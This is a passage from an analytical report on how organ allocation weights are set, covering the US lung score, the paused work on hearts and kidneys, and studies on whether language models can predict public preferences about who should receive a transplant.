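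Participants and committee members disagreed most clearly about how to balance urgency against survival. The old lung score had given urgency two-thirds of the weight and survival one-third. The committee initially preferred about three-quarters for urgency and one-quarter for survival, but every group of participants gave survival at least 44%. Participants from the general public gave it 64%, although that figure comes from about ten people.

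According to an OPTN slide presentation (2021), the committee's final exercise gave urgency a weight of 29% and survival 13%. The committee asked the registry to simulate weights similar to these, equal weights of 21% each, and versions that gave much more weight to distance or to being hard to match. The score that took effect in 2023 gave urgency and survival 25 points each.

This equal balance is closer to what the participants wanted than to what the committee had first preferred. But by then the score measured survival over five years instead of one, and the committee also had the simulations to consider. The participants may have influenced the result, but we can't tell from the figures how much.

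The board has the final vote, and it can change the weights again. In October 2025, HRSA reported that more lungs had been going to patients out of sequence since the new score took effect. This happens when someone offers or accepts an organ outside the ranking order. The board asked the lung committee for changes that would reduce the practice, and the committee replied that it had already fallen almost to its earlier level (OPTN, 2025). The committee's simulations also linked a distance weight above 15% to more deaths on the waiting list, with short patients at particular risk of losing out.

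All the committee's members were uncomfortable making a change at that point. But they voted nine to none, with three abstentions, that if the board had to act, the most responsible option was to raise the weight for distance from 10% to 15% and change the distance ratings. The board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight as an emergency measure that would expire after 12 months unless the board adopted it permanently. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that the system now uses the new weight and ratings.

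Public comment on the change came after the vote and closed on 3 July 2026, according to HRSA (2026). The Lung Transplant Foundation reported that nearly 350 people had submitted comments through its website, more than had taken part in the 2020 exercise. The site offered an automated letter opposing the change, so the number reflects the campaign's reach but is weak evidence of wider opinion.

Participants in 2020 had ranked distance last, so the board moved the weights away from their preferences. It may still have had a good reason, because the weights for urgency and survival don't decide who gets the lungs if hospitals and organ recovery organisations bypass the ranking. Giving distance more weight could make the ranking easier to follow and so give the other weights more effect, which even someone who considers distance unimportant in itself could support.

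Early results from the new lung system are encouraging. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (Krynychka and Hartwig, 2026), a review of the first studies, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, but also longer journeys for the organs and more allocation out of sequence. Hartwig chaired the lung committee, so the review is not wholly independent. Comparisons of the years before and after 2023 also can't show how much of the improvement came from the weights.

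### Kidneys, livers and hearts

The United States has adopted a composite allocation score of this kind only for lungs. David Weimer, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes similar proposals for kidneys, pancreases and livers. They share five goals with the lung score: helping the sickest, improving survival, helping patients who are hard to match, giving priority to groups such as children and former living donors, and placing organs efficiently.

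In July 2025, HRSA paused all new work on continuous distribution until the OPTN made meaningful progress on out-of-sequence allocation. By then, according to an HRSA list, the OPTN had published updates for public comment on livers and hearts in summer 2024 and on kidneys in winter 2025. Members of the heart committee objected that the pause would waste years of work and leave a flawed system in place (OPTN, 2025). In a memo the following month, HRSA (2025) named hearts as a possible next organ but first asked for plans to monitor and limit out-of-sequence allocation.

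HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) confirmed the pause in January. An agenda from OPTN (2026) shows that in August 2026 the board was still discussing a policy on out-of-sequence offers before sending it for public comment. That month's progress report from HRSA (2026) did not announce a restart. Kidneys, livers and hearts therefore still follow their older rules, which sort heart patients into six tiers.

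### Asking about results instead of patients

While the pause continues, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) have argued in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that the OPTN was asking the wrong question. Surveys usually ask which patient should get an organ or which feature should count more, and the researchers say these questions confuse means with ends. They would instead ask people what results they want from the whole system, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list, and use a computer to find the policy that best achieves those results. They adapt the distinction between means and ends from earlier work on kidney exchange by John Dickerson and Tuomas Sandholm.

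Suppose a respondent always chooses the sicker of two heart patients because she wants fewer people to die waiting. A system that followed her choices might leave healthier patients waiting until they became very sick, when a transplant would do less good. One participant in the lung exercise raised this worry. The respondent might reject such a system if she saw its results. A survey about individual patients would not reveal this, because the effect builds up over thousands of decisions.

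Zilberstein and colleagues chose six results with advice from clinical experts. Participants compared two hypothetical systems, each described by all six results, and could say the choice was too close to call. The table shows one comparison and the average weight the study found for each result.

| Result | System A | System B | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 9.7 | 10.4 | 0.37 |
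| Patients without a transplant who survive a year on the list | 53.5% | 67.4% | 0.28 |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% | 0.12 |
| Patients from disadvantaged communities who get a transplant | 62.6% | 57.2% | 0.09 |
| Hard-to-match patients who get a transplant | 26.0% | 26.8% | 0.10 |
| Miles that a heart travels | 854 | 805 | 0.04 |

The screen also showed the percentages as numbers of people. System B would have 692 fewer deaths a year than system A, but 55 fewer patients from disadvantaged communities would get a transplant. People choosing between two patients never see such trade-offs.

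The questions are adaptive, as in Johnston and colleagues' survey. The algorithm uses up to 30 of them to rule out sets of weights that conflict with a participant's answers. If more precision is needed, she compares further systems, and the algorithm uses her answers to eliminate other systems that must be worse. In theory, this is certain to get close to the right weights if her answers are consistent and her preferences are a weighted sum.

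The researchers assume a weighted sum partly because the alternatives would require asking people too many questions. They prove that if they assumed only that improving a result never makes an option worse overall, the information needed to find the best option could grow exponentially with the number of results. This is a good practical reason to assume a weighted sum, but it isn't evidence that people think that way. For example, someone might care much more about deaths when they are common than when they are rare, and a weighted sum can't represent that.

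Twenty-six people finished the survey, answering about 40 questions on average. They then answered ten more, which the researchers used to test each person's model. The models predicted 75.8% of these answers correctly, or 80% when the researchers left out "too close to call". None of the language models they tried did better on the people who had explained their choices.

Accuracy rose to 91.2% when the researchers did not count errors on questions where the model scored the two systems within 0.1 of each other. This suggests that most mistakes came on close choices. But 0.1 is a generous margin, because in the study's later simulations the gap in total value between the current heart policy and the best one the researchers could build was only 0.133.

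### What the heart simulations show

To build a policy, Zilberstein and colleagues first averaged the participants' weights. They then used records of US heart patients and donors from January to March 2019 to calculate which allocations would have produced the highest value if someone had known in advance which patients and donors would appear. They trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without knowing the future, and tested it on records from April to December. The table compares the network with the current policy, a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life, and the best allocation possible in hindsight.

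| Result | Current policy | Most years gained | Optimised policy | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survive a year on the list without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Get a transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Disadvantaged communities: get a transplant | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
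| Hard to match: get a transplant | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles that a heart travels | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Total value under the average weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best possible value | 66% | 92% | 95% | 100% |

Most of the improvement from 66% to 95% that the researchers emphasise comes from choosing patients who are predicted to gain more years of life. The simple rule does this without using anyone's preferences and reaches 92%, so the survey's weights add only three percentage points. Those three points still matter to some patients, because the optimised policy raises the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities from 60.8% under the simple rule to 66.2%, with almost no loss in years of life.

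The comparison also favours the optimised policy, because the researchers scored it with the same weights they had built it to maximise. The current policy was not designed to maximise those weights, so it was bound to score worse. A fairer test would show new participants the results of all three policies, without naming them, and ask which they prefer. Johnston and colleagues did something similar for critical care beds by asking people to choose between two recommended policies.

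The weights are uncertain. Zilberstein and colleagues recruited their 26 participants through academic communities, so the sample may not represent transplant centres, patients or the public, even though the researchers point out that it is similar in number to the large US heart transplant centres. They also excluded people who gave up partway, after about eight questions on average. Comparing two systems on six results is demanding, and people who find it hard to put a number on a death may have been more likely to stop.

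Opinions varied a good deal even among those who finished. The average weight for survival on the waiting list was 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.20, so some participants must have cared about it far more than others. The average for years of life was higher, at 0.37, but with only 26 people the difference could be due to chance.

That disagreement hardly affects the simulated results, because survival on the waiting list, the second most important outcome to participants, was between 87.3% and 87.6% under every policy. In the sample question, the two systems differed on it by almost 14 percentage points. The researchers deliberately asked about hypothetical systems, including impossible ones, so that the weights would still be useful if medicine or the supply of donors changed. But this means participants may spend much of their effort on trade-offs that no real policy can offer.

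Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu (2026), in *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery*, take the other approach. As Zilberstein and colleagues describe it, they ask people which kidney policies they prefer among those a simulator has shown to be possible, so every question is about a choice that someone could really make. But the set may not include the best policy, and researchers may have to ask again when the set changes. Asking about specific proposals seems more useful for a national committee that is deciding between a few of them, while general weights are better for designing a new policy.

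Both approaches depend on the simulator. The years of life in the heart study are projections, and a policy that selects for the highest projected gain will tend to pick patients whose gains the model has overestimated. Hospitals may also change their behaviour under a new policy. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, an earlier paper by much the same group, makes this criticism of simulated heart policies. That 2026 paper explains that hospitals face a strategic choice about heart pumps under the current rules, because putting a patient on certain temporary pumps can raise the patient's priority. Replaying the 2019 records can't show what hospitals would do to raise their patients' priority if the rules changed.

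The optimised policy would also send hearts farther, 731 miles on average instead of 610. This has little effect on the participants' total because distance has a weight of only 0.04, but it could cause problems in practice. The lung board raised the weight for distance because it believed that long journeys and complicated logistics were making people depart from the ranking. If the same happened with hearts, the real system would not produce the simulated results.

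### What system-level questions leave out

The six results in the heart study do not include age, time spent waiting, dependents or responsibility for illness, so participants can't say whether these features should count. A policy can still affect patients differently depending on these features. For example, a policy that aims for more years of life will usually favour a 35-year-old over a 65-year-old. A participant who chose that policy might not realise this, and might object if she had to choose between the two patients.

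Adding a result for each missing feature, such as the share of organs that go to people whose drinking caused their illness, would not capture what most people mean by responsibility. Someone who thinks a heavy drinker should give way to an otherwise identical patient is comparing two patients' claims, and that comparison can't be measured by a system-wide figure. She has no reason to want drinkers in general to receive a smaller share of organs. That share could fall simply because fewer drinkers needed transplants, and she would not think the system fairer as a result.

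Priority for former living donors raises the same difficulty. One argument for it is that it encourages donation, and researchers could measure whether it does. Another is that the system owes something to a person who gave an organ to a stranger, even if the priority never persuaded anyone to donate.

People also have views about which means are acceptable. Most respondents in the kidney and ventilator surveys said that race should not count, even though a rule that used it might improve some overall result. A computer given only a list of goals may use any information that helps achieve them, including a postcode that is a proxy for race or wealth. Researchers would have to prohibit this separately, and they would need to ask about individual patients or features to learn what people want to prohibit.

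The finished policy is also harder to explain. A lung patient can see how many points the score gave for urgency and how many for distance, and can argue that one of the weights is wrong. A heart patient passed over by a neural network could learn that the policy saves more years of life overall, but not why it chose someone else that day. Zilberstein and colleagues say that other optimisation methods could replace the neural network, so researchers could instead look for the best points system, which might achieve less but which patients could check.

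System-level questions leave out personal details, which removes some opportunities for prejudice. Seattle's dialysis committee could reward candidates for going to church because its members knew who went. Someone who sees only the number of deaths and transplants can't favour people who live as she does, though she also loses the chance to express views about fairness between patients.

Researchers could use both kinds of question to find out why people choose as they do. They might first ask a respondent to choose between individual patients, then show her the simulated results of a system that always followed her choices. Suppose she favours the sickest patients and learns that her system would save fewer years of life without preventing any deaths on the waiting list. If she changes her mind, she had probably misjudged what her choices would achieve. If she understands the figures and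 still favours the sickest, she may believe they have a claim to be treated first, whatever the overall results.

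## Can a language model stand in for the public?

Most people will answer only a few dozen questions about kidney patients, while a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer thousands. Because the model learns from vast amounts of text, including many people's opinions about fairness, it might be able to predict what the public would choose.

There are two proposals for using a language model. In the first, researchers replace the survey by describing two patients to the model and treating its answer as a prediction of what people would say. The second keeps the survey but trains the model on people's choices so that it can advise on new cases. Its main attraction over a weighted sum is that a language model can read a case described in ordinary words, including facts that no survey covered.

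### Asking a model instead of people

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested the first proposal by giving nine language models questions that people had answered in earlier kidney studies. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. All nine came out in 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

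The first test used 14 pairs of patients from McElfresh and colleagues' study of indecision. Nine pairs differed in only one feature (age, drinking or number of dependents), and the other five differed in at least two. Each model went through all 14 pairs 60 times. When only age or drinking differed, the models nearly always agreed with most people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker.

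The models did worse on dependents. Most people chose the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the one with fewer. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models agreed with people when only dependents differed, but not when age or drinking differed too. Claude 3.5 Haiku also switched to the other patient in five of the 14 pairs when the researchers described patient B first. In all five, the patients had different numbers of dependents.

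The models also disagreed with people, and with one another, about which features mattered most. Dickerson and colleagues gave them the same 28 comparisons between eight patients that Freedman and colleagues had used. The table shows how often two of those patients were chosen over the others.

| Who chose | Healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker | Healthy 70-year-old light drinker |
|---|---|---|
| People | 63% | 56% |
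| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 68% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72% | 47% |

Of the nine models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked all eight patients in the same order as people did. Five put the older light drinker ahead of the younger heavy drinker. The DeepSeek models almost always chose the younger patient, even if that patient drank heavily and had had cancer. If a hospital replaced its survey with one of these models, changing supplier could therefore reverse its policy on drinking.

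The researchers also used pairs of patients that Boerstler and colleagues had designed to be either easy or divisive. The models matched people on the easy pairs, but on several of the divisive ones most models chose the patient most people had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and hours a patient could work, and less to waiting time and obesity. The models were therefore least reliable on divisive choices, where a hospital would have the greatest need for a survey.

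### When a model can leave the choice to chance

In McElfresh and colleagues' experiment, people who could toss a coin instead of choosing a patient did so 30% of the time. Dickerson and colleagues gave language models the same option, and most rarely or never used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though still much less than people did. Replacing the coin with an answer such as "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" changed a few models' responses somewhat, but all the models still nearly always picked a patient.

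Newer models gave very different answers in a related test. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026. They ran seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, making 19 versions. Each version chose whether to give a kidney to patient A, to patient B, or to one of them at random. Patient B used to smoke, take drugs or drink heavily but has stopped, and patient A never did any of these things.

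In an earlier study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to A, 3.2% gave it to B, and the rest chose at random. Most of the models chose at random nearly every time. Versions with extended reasoning gave the kidney to A in 9.4% of answers, compared with 24.7% for versions without it. But Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A, and GPT-5.4 mini chose B about a fifth of the time.

On a five-point scale, the models rated patients' responsibility for behaviour like patient B's at 4.43 on average, almost the same as people's 4.42. But they rated deciding by past behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found a similar leaning in 11 models. When principles of medical ethics conflicted, all 11 favoured justice most often, and they usually interpreted it as equal shares rather than more for those in greater need.

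The older models hardly ever left the choice to chance, while the newer ones nearly always did. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to the scenario, in which the patients differ only in past behaviour, which makes no medical difference. They also checked that the wording of the third option did not explain the result. Their explanation is plausible, but the two studies used mostly different models, so changes in training may have contributed too. Giving the newer models the original 14 pairs would help separate the two explanations.

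A model that isn't offered a lottery must choose between patients on some other basis, even when their medical claims are equal. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) asked a version of GPT-5 to make 30,618 choices about scarce services, such as an early appointment with a specialist. They told it that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. By their estimates, it would choose an Indigenous patient over an otherwise identical white patient 81% of the time, and a patient with a high-status job over an hourly worker only 31% of the time. It also chose the patient presented first in 77% of comparisons. No people answered the same questions, so we can't tell from this study how far the model differed from the public. But race is one of the features that people most widely say should not count.

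A model's answer can depend even on what it has already written. Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, asked four models how strongly to prioritise each of two patients, then added a sentence about a fact such as the patients' income or sex. They tested eight such facts on each model. In half of the 32 combinations, the effect of the new fact differed significantly depending on whether the model was shown its own earlier answer. Someone using a model to predict public opinion would have to decide which of the two results to believe.

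### Matching the majority and matching the spread

Across the 14 pairs in Dickerson and colleagues' study, people chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers. The corresponding figures for the models ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers appear to have compared each model's answers with its own usual choice, so a model that always disagreed with the public would score 0%. The models' figures therefore measure how varied their answers are, not whether they agree with people's.

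A single person asked 60 times would also vary less than 60 different people, so it may seem unfair to compare one model with a crowd. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would probably use one model for every case, so the variety of that model's answers matters. Making a model's output more random did not make its answers varied enough. At the highest setting they tried, GPT-4o still gave the same answer all ten times for 12 of the 14 pairs.

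Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, found the same lack of variety in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They gave 12 models and 25 US doctors 50 medical dilemmas, some about transplants. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option. Yet the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas, and its answers didn't vary more when the doctors were more divided.

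The 12 models differed from one another, and the study found no significant difference between the range of their values and the range of the doctors'. Consulting several models would therefore reveal more disagreement than consulting one. But the models are not a sample of the public, so if nine of the 12 favour the younger patient, it doesn't follow that three-quarters of people do.

A model can match the majority without matching the spread of opinion. Suppose 60% of people surveyed would give a kidney to a 35-year-old and 40% to a 65-year-old. A model that always chooses the younger patient matches the majority and correctly predicts 60% of individual answers. A model that randomly chooses the younger patient 60% of the time reproduces the spread but correctly predicts only 52% of individual answers (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Developers who judge a model by how many answers it predicts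 therefore have a reason to make it ignore the minority. To test whether a model captures disagreement, they should compare its percentages with the survey's.

A hospital can ignore the spread of public opinion if it only wants to follow the majority, but not if it wants to hold lotteries when opinion is closely divided or to draw weights from the range of opinion, as Freedman proposed. Methods that give minorities a proportional say need more than the correct percentages for every pair of patients, because those percentages don't show whether the same people are outvoted each time.

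Choosing a patient at random doesn't represent disagreement either. If a hospital followed one randomly chosen person's answer from the study of past behaviour, patient A would get the kidney about 82% of the time (67.6% from people who chose A, plus half of the 29.2% who wanted a random choice). Under the models' usual answer, a random choice, A would get it 50% of the time.

### Training a model on people's choices

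Dickerson and colleagues tested the second proposal by fine-tuning four smaller models, which means training existing models further on new examples. They used the answers from McElfresh and colleagues' larger experiment and trained separate versions for the people who had to choose and those who could toss a coin. They trained each version on 3,960 answers, the first 30 from each person, and tested it on each person's last ten. For comparison, they trained a decision tree and a small neural network on the survey answers alone.

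| Model | Had to choose: before | Had to choose: after | Could toss a coin: before | Could toss a coin: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6% | – | 64.4% |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6% | – | 66.6% |

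Fine-tuning brought the language models' preferences on drinking and dependents closer to people's. But the best fine-tuned model only matched the two simple models, so its pretraining gave it no clear advantage.

The fine-tuned models also began to toss coins, which none of them had done before. But the person had chosen a patient on more than 60% of the questions where a model tossed a coin, and the models failed to toss a coin on more than 75% of the questions where the person did. This may be little better than chance. If people toss a coin on 30% of questions, a model that did so equally often but at random would be wrong on 70% of its tosses and miss 70% of the people's tosses.

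The test questions used the same three features as the training questions and came from the same people. The study therefore does not show whether a fine-tuned model could handle a fact the survey left out, and that ability is the main reason to prefer a language model to a weighted sum.

A tool that advises one surgeon would have to learn that surgeon's values. Dickerson and colleagues tested whether larger models could do this without fine-tuning, by showing them 20 of a person's choices and asking them to predict the next 20. The examples hardly helped. Accuracy rose from 58.5% to 64.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 60.5% to 57.2% for GPT-4o. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices predicted 82.4% of the next ones correctly, so the choices contained plenty of information that the language models did not use.

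The heart transplant study gave language models more help, and one of them was much newer. Zilberstein and colleagues had asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems and invited them to explain their answers. Thirteen of the 26 participants gave at least one explanation. The language models received each participant's earlier answers and any explanations, then predicted ten further answers. Each participant's own linear model, a weighted sum, predicted these answers with an average accuracy of 82.3%. The best language-model method, which gave the recent model gpt-6-luna the linear model's prediction as a hint, reached 79.2%. Without the hint, gpt-6-luna reached 73.1%.

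Those percentages amount to 107, 103 and 95 correct answers out of 130, and a gap of four answers could easily be luck. But gpt-6-luna would have got 107 right by copying the hint every time, so on balance its departures from the hint made its predictions worse. The comparison also favoured the linear model, because the survey's questions were chosen to pin down linear weights and some participants may have explained only one answer. The result is a good reason not to assume that a language model will capture people's values better than a simple formula, but it is only weak evidence that the formula is better.

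### Why a perfect match would not be enough

If a future model reproduced both the majority's choices and the spread of opinion, it would save the cost of a survey. But it would also reproduce people's factual mistakes and prejudices, so its accuracy would not show who should get a kidney.

A mismatch also doesn't show that the model is wrong. Hosseini and colleagues point out that there is no consensus that past behaviour should affect who gets a kidney, and they endorse neither the public's answer nor the models'. They also found that the models rated patients as much less responsible if they couldn't have known that their behaviour was dangerous, while people's ratings hardly changed. The models' answers fit the principle of informed consent better than people's do, which is a reason to ask whether people have overlooked something.

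Hosseini and colleagues think that part of the model's preference for equal chances may come from training that penalises answers that look discriminatory, though they doubt that this explains the whole pattern. To the extent that training does explain the preference, a hospital that asked a language model what the public wants would be getting the preferences of the company that trained it, which is a reason not to defer to the model.
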